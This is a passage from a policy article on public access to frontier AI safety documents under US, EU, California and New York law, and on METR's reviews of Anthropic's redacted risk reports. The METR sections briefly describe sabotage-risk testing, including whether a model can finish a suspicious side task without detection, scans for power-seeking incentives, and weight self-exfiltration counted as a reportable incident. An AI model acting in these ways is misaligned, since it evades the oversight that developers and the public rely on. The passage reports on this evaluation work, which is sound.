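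But along with a company's private business information, the 28 records document a government decision about who gets to use a powerful model first. Early access could let a bank or a hospital repair its software before criminals obtain the same tools, while its competitors remain exposed. In its request, Protect Democracy cites a Wall Street Journal report that Trump takes a close personal interest in companies' political donations, and argues that the public cannot rule out favouritism while the names and criteria are secret. The request contains no evidence that donations influenced any of these choices.

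Exemption 4 has no public-interest override, so the importance of this question to the public is no ground for a judge to order disclosure.

The government could answer part of the concern without naming anyone. It could give the number of partners in each industry and country, or publish the criteria for choosing them. A policy proposal described by the Federation of American Scientists would have it publish the criteria and add independent assessment. Readers could then judge whether the criteria were fair, but they would still have to trust officials to apply them properly, unless a watchdog with access to the names could check.

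The draft executive order is probably the easiest record to justify withholding, because it is a draft and includes discussion between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. But withholding it leaves unanswered one of the simplest questions Protect Democracy asked, which was what legal authority supports the two programs. In response, the government identified an early version of the order that created them. The agencies may have no separate legal analysis, or they may have one that their search missed. They could still state the legal basis in a sentence without releasing any lawyer's advice.

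Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these exemptions in the documents it reviewed in early November. Protect Democracy can ask the judge to examine the government's claims and perhaps to read the seven pages in private. A ruling could take months, and the losing side could appeal.

### When government testers stop publishing

The public may have even more use for the test results than for the framework, which is a set of rules. On May 5, 2026, the Commerce Department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) presented as a turn towards closer oversight. Later that month, the details disappeared from a government website. ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, which carried a Reuters report, says the link first led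 to an error message and then to the website of CAISI, the government's AI tester. The reason for the deletion was not clear.

CAISI may now publish much less. Citing national security, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, has told it to stop publishing reports on its evaluations of advanced models, according to *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*, an article on the investment news site Value The Markets. No law required CAISI to publish its earlier evaluations, such as the one of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an official could end the practice with an instruction.

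If the instruction stands, people who want to read a CAISI evaluation will have to request it from the Commerce Department. Even if Exemption 4 does not cover CAISI's own conclusions, the Protect Democracy case suggests that the government would claim Exemption 1. Without CAISI's public reports, requesters may not know which evaluations exist.

A request to the UK's AI Security Institute would fall under the UK's Freedom of Information Act, because the institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department would have to weigh the public interest before withholding a test result on general national security or commercial grounds, but not before withholding information that came from the intelligence agencies. Separate rules protect information that a company supplied in confidence. A requester who was refused could complain for free to the Information Commissioner,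 who can order a release, subject to appeal. The American ombuds office cannot order a release, so Protect Democracy needed lawyers and a federal judge to challenge the withholding of seven pages.

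## The EU AI Act: model documentation on request

The EU's AI Act requires developers to document the general-purpose models they put on the EU market, but only the AI Office and downstream providers (companies that build their own AI systems on someone else's model) have a right to ask developers for that documentation. The AI Office can also ask on behalf of national regulators. Everyone else has to ask the Commission for copies of whatever developers have sent it, and it is unclear whether the Commission would have to release a full model report.

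### Who can ask for what

Article 53 of the Act requires developers to prepare two sets of documents. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they write the more detailed set for the AI Office and provide it when the office asks. They must give the other set to downstream providers without waiting for a request. These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to document models that were on the market before the duties began.

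Developers of free, open-source models do not have to prepare either set unless the model poses a "systemic risk". A model is normally classed as posing one if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, as frontier models' training does.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documentation from a developer and set the deadline, but the AI Office may ask only for items strictly necessary for its tasks at the time. It cannot collect every developer's files in case they become useful later, so the Commission may never receive much of the documentation the Act requires.

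Many of the practical details are in the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of rules that developers can follow to show they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed it. Measure 1.2 of the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires signatories to publish contact details for requests from the AI Office and downstream providers. A downstream provider can ask for information beyond the standard documentation, and the developer must answer within 14 days except in exceptional circumstances.

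A downstream provider has a right to more information only if it needs it to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act, and the developer may still protect its trade secrets. A company that makes software for hospitals could reasonably ask how often a model gives dangerous medical advice. It would find it harder to justify asking whether an early version of the model deceived its testers. The developer is the first to judge whether a request meets these conditions.

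### What the documentation form covers

The transparency chapter comes with a Model Documentation Form, which signatories can fill in to meet their duty. The form marks which items are for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. The table shows the main subjects.

| Subject | AI Office, on request | Downstream providers, without a request | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks and rules on acceptable use | Yes | Yes | No duty to publish |
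| Architecture, size, and input and output formats | Yes | Yes | No duty to publish |
| Instructions and tools for building the model into a product | Yes | Yes | No duty to publish |
| Training data | Detailed information | Type, origin and selection methods | A summary of the content |
| Training process | Yes | No | No duty to publish |
| Computing power and energy used | Yes | No | No duty to publish |

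The form describes what a model is, how the developer made it and how to use it. It does not cover the results of dangerous-capability tests or the rate at which safeguards fail, so downstream providers learn little from it about the model's dangers. Developers of models with systemic risk must document their safety tests separately, and only the AI Office has a right to that documentation.

The public summary of training data may help an author find out whether a developer used a certain collection of books, but it does not show whether the model can help someone make a weapon. The transparency chapter encourages signatories to consider publishing more of the form, without requiring it.

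Signatories must keep the documentation up to date and store earlier versions for ten years after a model's release, whereas companies often do not guarantee that earlier versions of documents on their websites will stay available. The stored versions would help an investigator learn what a developer knew about a model at the time of an accident, even if the developer had since replaced the model.

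The form may also require less than the Act does. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* (2026) summarizes a complaint by a member of the European Parliament that the code exempts developers from documenting energy use in some circumstances, although the Act requires it. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the complaint on February 19, 2026. If the member is right, a developer may have no energy figure to provide even if the AI Office asks for one.

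### Asking a developer and complaining to the Commission

OpenAI's online form, *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry*, accepts requests for model documentation and complaints about copyright. Its introduction does not restrict it to downstream providers, so a journalist could presumably send a request, but OpenAI would have no duty under the Act to answer. Google's *EU AI Act Model Documentation Point Of Contact* names the AI Office, national authorities and downstream providers in its title, and visitors must select their role before continuing. Journalists and independent researchers do not belong to any of these three groups.

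Neither page gives the number of requests the company has received, answered or refused, and the transparency chapter does not require signatories to report these figures. The public cannot tell from these pages whether developers meet the 14-day limit. A group of small software companies could find out by sending test requests, as the EEB did with retailers.

A downstream provider that gets no answer, or a poor one, can complain to the European Commission. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) opened on July 31, 2026, two days before the Commission could begin fining developers. The complainant must complete and sign a form, explain why it counts as a downstream provider, and give enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. It can do this in any official EU language. A complaint can concern missing documentation,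 copyright, serious incidents, cybersecurity or a developer's failure to assess systemic risks.

The Commission keeps complaints confidential but does not accept anonymous ones. Confidentiality may not help much if the complaint is about a single unanswered request, because the developer will probably remember who sent it. A small company may hesitate to complain about a developer whose model its whole product depends on. Employees and others with a professional connection to a developer can report it anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool.

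The complaints page sets no deadline for the Commission's decision and gives no figures on complaints. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) governs how the Commission evaluates models and fines developers. Under this regulation, if a complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must give the complainant a chance to comment before closing the case without a fine.

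### The full model report and the public summary

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, applies only to models with systemic risk and covers most of what a reader interested in danger would want. It requires each signatory to send the AI Office two main documents without being asked: its safety framework and a model report for each model. The framework is due within five business days of the company's final approval. The model report is due by the time the model goes on the market, although a company acting in good faith can deliver it up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version.

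The model report has to contain:

- all evaluation results that help in understanding the systemic risks, with an explanation of how the company ran and scored the tests
- at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- the safeguards, how they meet the code's requirements, and their limitations
- the company's measures against theft of the model
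- available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows
- a general description of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months

The random samples let officials check whether a test measured what the company believes it measured. The company may redact the report only if national security law requires it. The company must also update the report when its reasons for considering the risk acceptable no longer hold. For its most capable models, it must normally send an update at least every six months.

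The AI Office should therefore have the unredacted document that a US agency may never receive. But the timing leaves a gap for models a developer uses only internally. The Commission's guidelines count some internal use as placing a model on the market, for example when that use is essential for a service to customers. A model that only helps the company's own researchers may not qualify, so the AI Office might learn about it mainly from the future plans section of another model's report.

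Measure 10.2 requires a signatory to publish a summary of its framework and model reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary of a model report must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards in general terms. The signatory may remove passages if publishing them would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It does not have to publish a summary for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already met the code's criteria for a safe reference model.

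The necessity condition leaves a lot of room for argument. A developer could claim that publication is unnecessary because the AI Office already has the full report. The best counterargument is that outsiders often find mistakes that both a company and its regulator miss, so publication does help to assess the risk. The measure names no one to settle the question in advance, so the developer decides first and the AI Office would have to object if it disagreed.

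Some signatories publish more than a general summary. Anthropic publishes system cards and redacted risk reports, and OpenAI published an account of the Hugging Face incident. Measure 10.2 probably makes little difference to what these companies release now. It would matter more if one of them became less open, or for a signatory that had never published much. In those cases, the measure's weak wording would be a problem.

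Measure 10.2 does not cover incident reports. Signatories must report to the AI Office within two days if their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights out of secure storage. The deadline is ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. The code does not require companies to publish these reports, even in summary.

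### Could a member of the public get the full report?

Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's general law on access to documents, covers documents the Commission received from companies as well as those it wrote. But under the European Commission's *Detailed rules for the application of Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (2024), only EU citizens and people or organizations based in the EU have a right to apply. A British or American safety researcher based outside the EU would need an eligible colleague to send the request.

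The Commission must also hold the document. The safety chapter lets a developer provide "access" to a model report through a link or a secure channel, so the report might stay on the company's server. US law raises a similar question about whether an agency controls a document that its officials have only viewed. The argument for disclosure is somewhat stronger in the EU, because the Commission's rules require officials to register important information that is not short-lived, and a registered document counts as held by the Commission. Requesters cannot get documentation that the AI Office has never requested, because the Commission has no duty to obtain it for them.

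If the Commission holds the report, the developer's next defence would be Article 78 of the AI Act, which requires the Commission and others who receive information under the Act to respect its confidentiality, especially trade secrets and intellectual property. Samwald and colleagues' chapter confirms that Article 78 applies to information sent to the AI Office under the code. But this duty does not make every page confidential. As in the PTC and MSD cases, the developer would have to explain why releasing a particular passage, such as an alarming test result, would harm it.

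Regulation 1049/2001 has its own exemptions. The Commission can withhold information to protect a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure. The public security exemption has no such override, and the EU institutions have wide discretion over grounds of this kind, as the Ombudsman noted in an inquiry into documents about the AI Act. Security is thus probably the Commission's strongest reason to withhold passages on how a model could help with a biological or cyber attack. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the overall risk rating or the number of times a model acted against its instructions.

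The Commission would normally have to consult the developer, which may get as little as five working days to reply. If the Commission decides to release the report over the developer's objection, it must wait ten working days so that the developer can go to court. A successful request would make the report available to everyone, because the Commission has to publish released documents online and cannot refuse them to later requesters. This is close to the "release to all" rule that the US government tried and did not adopt.

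### How requests about the AI Act have gone

People have already asked the Commission for less sensitive documents about the AI Act. On January 7, 2025, Michael Veale, a law professor in London, requested all responses to a public consultation on general-purpose AI. The Commission had told participants that it might publish their responses, so he expected no difficulty. The correspondence is public on AskTheEU, a website for sending requests to EU institutions.

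The Commission first asked Veale for his postal address, then told him that it no longer accepted requests from people who were not EU citizens, according to the letters he collected in *All responses to the consultation on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI*. The digital department nevertheless dealt with the request, which Veale narrowed to 15 documents, mostly contributions from public authorities. He found that at least eight of the 15 were missing attachments, which in many cases contained the whole substance of the response.

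In September Veale asked for a review. The Commission extended its deadline to October 28 and missed it. In November the digital department registered his January request again under a new number, then missed the extended deadline of December 22. Almost a year after he first wrote, he was still waiting for a complete answer about documents whose authors had known they might become public.

Another researcher had an experience similar to Veale's. They asked in December 2025 for documents on how the Code of Practice had been drafted, and the digital department took about two months to propose a limit of 15 documents. It later released some files. Someone requesting a single model report would not reach that limit but might face similar delays.

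An earlier dispute ended better for the requester. In April 2023 a nongovernmental organization asked the Commission's trade department for its correspondence about the proposed AI Act. By August it had received no reply, so it complained to the Ombudsman. The Commission then identified 14 documents. It released three in full and seven with personal data removed, and withheld all or part of the other four to protect trade negotiations.

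The organization complained again, and during the inquiry the Commission agreed to release more. According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give full public access*, the Commission changed its mind because time had passed and some of the negotiations were over. The new release came in September 2024, 17 months after the request, when the AI Act was already law and the documents could no longer help anyone influence it.

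These cases are about lobbying and lawmaking, and none involves a developer's secrets. They are reasonable evidence of how slow the process can be, but they do not establish what the Commission would do with a model report.

### The refusal of X's risk report

The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. It requires the largest platforms to assess every year risks such as illegal content and harm to children, send the Commission a report, and later publish it. X, formerly Twitter, delivered its first report on September 14, 2023. Less than two weeks later, Alexander Fanta, a journalist at the investigative news outlet Follow the Money, asked the Commission for the report (*X's DSA risk assessment*).

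The Commission refused in November 2023 because of X's commercial interests. In December it opened an investigation into X, and it also relied on that investigation when it rejected Fanta's second application in June 2024. It applied a general presumption of confidentiality instead of examining the report page by page. The EU courts have accepted such a presumption for several kinds of file, including merger and state aid cases.

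Fanta complained to the European Ombudsman, whose *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* rejected the presumption. The presumption is accepted in merger and state aid cases, where the law keeps outsiders away from the file and aims above all to protect professional secrecy. The Ombudsman reasoned that the DSA also limits who can see the investigation file, but requires platforms to publish their risk reports whether or not the Commission is investigating them, so those reports cannot be entirely confidential.

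The Commission defended its refusal by arguing that a report becomes part of the case file as soon as it arrives, and that an early release would take away X's right to redact it. It added that if X did not reply to a consultation, officials would have to judge highly sensitive information themselves and might face a lawsuit. It also called the wish to examine a platform's compliance a private interest.

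The European Ombudsman answered in her *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026) that the access law already provides for consulting the company, and that officials always have to make their own assessment. If a company's possible silence were a good reason for refusal, the Commission could never release a document that someone else had written. The Ombudsman also saw a growing public interest in timely information about such risks, partly because AI tools are developing quickly. These answers are convincing, especially the one about silence. But the Ombudsman cannot order a release. She closed the case on May 7, 2026, with a finding of maladministration, and Fanta did not get the document.

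Meanwhile, the duty to publish had partly worked. X put a redacted version of the report online on November 27, 2024, the last day the law allowed. That was 14 months after Fanta's request, which ended without result after more than two and a half years. Fanta considered the redactions excessive, and the Commission refused to review them for him. Most of what the public obtained in this case came from publication, but a working right to request documents would have let someone challenge the redactions.

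### Would an AI model report fare better?

In December 2024, the Commission wrote its broad view of confidentiality into its rules, with a presumption that releasing documents from certain procedures would harm protected interests. These procedures include competition cases, those under the DSA and the Digital Markets Act (a law on the largest online platforms), and "comparable administrative procedures". A requester can overcome the presumption only by demonstrating an overriding public interest, which is difficult without having seen the document.

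The rules do not name the AI Act, but the Commission could easily call an AI Act investigation comparable to those on the list. In *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency*, Privacy International objects that no EU court had accepted a presumption for either platform law when the Commission added them to the list, although an internal briefing note described the list as a summary of existing case law. If the group is right, extending the presumption to the AI Act would have even less support, since it would rest on an analogy with an untested category.

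De Capitani and ClientEarth have both challenged the rules in the General Court. The Ombudsman noted in her recommendation that the court has held that an institution's own rules must comply with Regulation 1049/2001. The Commission therefore cannot create a presumption just by listing it in its rules.

The table compares the features on which the Ombudsman's reasoning depended.

| | Merger and state aid files | X's risk report under the DSA | Model report under the AI Act |
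|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish the document | No | Yes, with redactions | Only a summary, if necessary, under a voluntary code |
| Outsiders' right to see the investigation file | No | No | No |
| Duty of confidentiality on the Commission | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Presumption of confidentiality | Accepted by the EU courts | Rejected by the Ombudsman | Unsettled |

The Ombudsman sided with Fanta mainly because of the publication duty, which a person asking for an AI model report could not rely on to the same extent. Measure 10.2 still helps, because it is based on the assumption that a company can describe its risk results and safeguards in public. At least those parts of a model report should therefore not be entirely secret. But the Commission could reply that EU lawmakers chose to require platforms, and not AI developers, to publish their reports.

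Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 gives the Commission another argument. It took effect on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Once the Commission has sent a developer its preliminary findings, the developer can see the documents they cite, with other parties' business secrets removed. Normally, only a few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read the whole file unredacted, sometimes only at the Commission's offices, and they may not share its contents with the developer that hired them. The regulation gives the public no access. A court could find that these rules restrict access in the same way as the rules for merger cases, and accept a presumption against disclosure.

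That argument is strongest for documents the Commission collects after it opens formal proceedings, because the regulation's main confidentiality rule covers only those. The rule does not cover a model report the Commission received at the model's launch, months before any proceedings. It also protects documents only "in so far as they contain business secrets or other confidential information", and the Commission can override a company's claim if there is an overriding interest in disclosure. These limits give some support to reviewing documents page by page, even those collected during proceedings.

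An open investigation would still make a request less likely to succeed. According to the European Commission's annual report, protecting inspections, investigations and audits accounted for 8.0% of the exemptions it applied to first applications in 2025, but 21.5% of those at the second stage. The Commission can also add this ground while a request is under way, as the X case shows. A model report would then be hardest to obtain when the Commission suspected a problem with the model.

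Most likely, the Commission would refuse a request for a full model report, and the Ombudsman would criticize the refusal if the Commission had not examined the report. If the report was not part of an investigation, a court might well agree with the Ombudsman, though the result is hard to predict. Even then, the requester would get a redacted version. It could include more than the developer's system card, because officials would have to justify each redaction under EU law instead of accepting the developer's choices. But if the dispute took as long as Fanta's, the developer of a leading model would normally have sent the AI Office about five updated reports before it ended.

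## California and New York: publication with redactions

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to publish their main safety documents online, so nobody has to request them. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027. But each company writes its own documents and decides what to redact, so readers, like people who file requests, still need to know what is missing and whether anyone outside the company can check.

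### What California requires

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is one-tenth of that. According to the copy of SB 53 in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, the total includes fine-tuning and other later changes to the model. Several duties apply only to large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

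| Document | Who must produce it | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Review at least once a year; publish major changes within 30 days | The public |
| Transparency report with basic facts | All frontier developers | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, within that report | Large developers | By the same date | The public |
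| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovering the incident | The Office of Emergency Services |

California's legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but not all companies reported consistently or in enough detail. A legal duty also makes it harder for developers to stop publishing. A large AI developer that stops publishing in California breaks the law, whereas the European Medicines Agency was able to suspend its own publication policy for almost five years.

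The framework must explain how the company sets its danger thresholds, uses outside testers, protects its model weights and manages the risks of using models internally. The law lets the company choose these thresholds. A company can therefore weaken its framework, but it has to publish the new version with its reasons.

A system card can serve as the transparency report. The developer must publish the report when it lets a third party use the model, unless the third party's main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving a bank early access to a new model would therefore seem to trigger this duty, while giving a government tester access would not. A model used only inside the company does not trigger it either. The report must include a way for people to contact the developer, but the law does not require the developer to answer their questions.

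California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. Violations include failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, and breaking the company's own framework. They also include materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. For a company just above the revenue threshold for large developers, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty clause does not cover smaller frontier developers. Only the Attorney General can bring such a case, so a reader who notices a missing report can complain but cannot sue to get it, as a requester can under freedom-of-information law.

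### What a company may remove

A developer may redact a published document where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the full text for five years.

SB 53's requirement that redactions be "necessary" is fairly strict, but the law doesn't assign anyone to apply it before publication. The European Food Safety Authority, by contrast, rules on each confidentiality claim itself. EU food law also has an exception for details relevant to safety, which California's trade-secret ground lacks. SB 53 doesn't require anyone to weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the public's interest in reading the passage.

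The duty to keep the full text doesn't give the public or the Office of Emergency Services a right to see it. The Attorney General could presumably obtain it during a lawsuit, so the rule is most likely to help after something has gone wrong, when investigators could check whether a company had redacted a warning by calling it a trade secret.

Companies can also leave material out without redacting anything, because the law requires only summaries of their risk assessments. If a summary omits an embarrassing test result, readers see no redaction mark and get no explanation. The ban on misleading statements covers the worst cases, but outsiders would rarely know enough to report them.

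California's SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the most serious risks if they tell the Attorney General or a federal authority that the company is breaking the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. These rules give some protection to the people best placed to compare the public text with the full one, but they depend on one of those people deciding to speak.

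### Reports that only the state receives

California's Public Records Act lets people request documents from state agencies, but SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports from it. The Office of Emergency Services can therefore withhold a report without finding that its release would do harm. The legislature reasoned that releasing these documents could endanger people or make an incident harder to deal with.

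That is a good reason to keep a report secret while a company is fixing the flaw that caused the incident. The reason is less convincing once the flaw is fixed, but the exemption has no time limit. It also covers the whole report, including passages that could not help an attacker.

From January 1, 2027, the Office must produce an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about incidents. Because few companies build frontier models, a detailed description could easily identify one, so the reports may have to be quite general. Officials can forward incident reports to the legislature, the Governor, other state agencies and the federal government. A copy in a federal agency's files could be subject to the US Freedom of Information Act, but Exemption 4 would probably protect much of it from disclosure.

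The exemption for internal-use summaries removes the only way an outsider might have used state law to learn about a model the company never releases. The public knows about the powerful internal model in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report because Anthropic's own policy provides for such reports. Another developer could meet its duties under SB 53 by sending the state a confidential summary.

### New York's law and the federal challenge

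New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). It would have given state officials access to unredacted safety documents, so that someone outside the company could compare them with the redacted versions.

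Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The second chamber passed the amendment on March 11, 2026, and she signed it on March 27, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert by the law firm Wiley.

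The amendment replaced much of the RAISE Act's text with language from California's law, though MultiState notes that it kept several important New York provisions. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the core transparency requirements remain largely intact. The main change in scope is that a large developer is now defined by revenue instead of computing power.

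New York's biggest departure from California may be its regulator. The Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, gets broad power to write rules and enforce the act. According to the law firm Davis Polk, a new office within the department will administer the act, and the state's Attorney General can enforce some of the duties. Bank supervisors routinely read confidential company files, and a regulator with that experience might ask harder questions about redactions than an emergency agency would, depending on the rules it writes.

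Both laws face opposition from the federal government. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order does not itself repeal a state law; Congress would have to override the law or a court would have to strike it down.

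SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. California can also let developers follow an equivalent federal system for reporting incidents, even one that sends no reports to California. The contract exception could matter for the White House's unpublished review of new models, because a contract that forbade a developer to describe the review might take precedence over the duty to publish.

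### One risk report in two versions

Readers can seldom compare a published risk document with its full text. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a partial exception, because the company gave a private version to METR, which tests AI models, and METR described some of the differences.

The report covers how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because models that help build better models could make progress too fast for people to test and control the results. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible.

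Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording accurately gave the company's central estimate, but it made a close judgment look certain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which readers of the public version would have had little reason to suspect.

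The accuracy of such statements matters more under California's law, because a large developer can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, which includes its thresholds. Outsiders can notice a breach only if they can tell when the company has passed a threshold. In this case, the public had to wait about three months after the report for METR's review, which appeared on November 5. That is faster than most of the contested requests in Europe, but still a long time for a frontier model.

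### The assessment with most of its evidence removed

On the same day, METR published the results of a longer investigation into the same question. Between August 12 and October 29, METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff working at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

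METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Much of the evidence that readers can see comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Calculation | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
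| Scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores, analysed in other reasonable ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Scores with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR also guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and called that judgement substantially uncertain.

The published scores alone are compatible with almost no acceleration or with nearly a tripling. METR had access to more evidence, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

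Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing information. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table resembles the index that the White House supplied for its 30 withheld records, with the advantage that METR wrote it rather than the organization withholding the material. But METR found some of the redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing the information removed.

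The missing material includes an analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This is one of the parts policymakers would most want to read, because bottlenecks would help determine whether the acceleration in AI R&D continues or slows.

Mowshowitz thinks METR was hinting that its unpublished case is stronger than its public one. That may be right, but METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to read it. Other experts might interpret the evidence differently, but they can't do so without seeing the redacted text.

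SB 53's rules on redaction cover documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law. METR published this assessment itself, so the duty to describe redactions probably did not apply. Readers know how much was redacted because METR had negotiated the right to disclose this.

### What an outside reviewer can vouch for

METR has read unredacted versions of Anthropic's reports since at least October 2025, when it published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Anthropic had supplied drafts with and without the redactions for the review. Anthropic's report covered the risk that a model might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe.

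METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on the model Claude Opus 4.6, shows how a reviewer can judge redactions. The public version omitted five passages. METR considered what kind of material they contained, whether Anthropic's stated reasons were accurate, whether the redactions fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

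Anthropic had labelled four of the five passages as intellectual property. METR broadly agreed, although it considered one of them commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property. Anthropic had labelled the fifth "public safety", and METR would have added operational security as a reason. METR judged that publishing the passages would have done the company some harm without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk, though some information from one of them could have been published with little harm.

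A reader who trusts METR can therefore worry less about those five passages. Other information that Anthropic gave METR privately seems to have mattered more. Anthropic had published results from experiments on whether the model could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

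METR also learned that an automated scan for incentives to seek power had failed on 4% of the model's training environments. A basic human check of those environments reassured METR. Readers know both facts because METR mentioned them in its review, but METR did not examine whether Anthropic should have included such information in the report. A reviewer can therefore approve every redaction without judging what the company chose to leave out.

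METR's work on the February 2026 risk report had the same gap. In its updated review of the section on automated research, METR said that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions. Yet the section relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey, which the public saw only in summary. METR did not review whether excluding the underlying evidence was appropriate.

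Many of METR's criticisms did not depend on secret material. In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed with the February report's conclusion but thought the report did not adequately support it. The staff survey had too few respondents and its questions were not detailed enough, so it provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sabotage report had also relied on a small staff survey to estimate the limits of the model's abilities. Any expert could have raised similar objections after reading the public summary if the company had described its method. An advantage of publication, even with redactions, is that criticism does not have to wait for one approved reviewer.

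The reviewer's independence also has limits. METR is unusually open about them in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers a pilot project with several companies. METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It stood by its conclusions, but wanted future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public.

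Those choices are understandable for an organization that depends on companies for access, but they mean that METR not objecting to a redaction is only moderate evidence that the redaction was justified. A reviewer normally sees what the company chooses to provide, and would have trouble detecting deliberate deception.

Reviews of other developers' models raise the same problem. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, staff member Lucas Sato listed what METR had redacted from the published version, including details of an "assurance checklist" and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. He wrote that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. He also thought it reasonable for OpenAI to review the text, because METR had not intended it as formal oversight. A government that wants to rely on reviews like METR's would need stronger terms, such as a right for the reviewer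 to appeal disputed redactions to an official.

### The case for redaction and the reply

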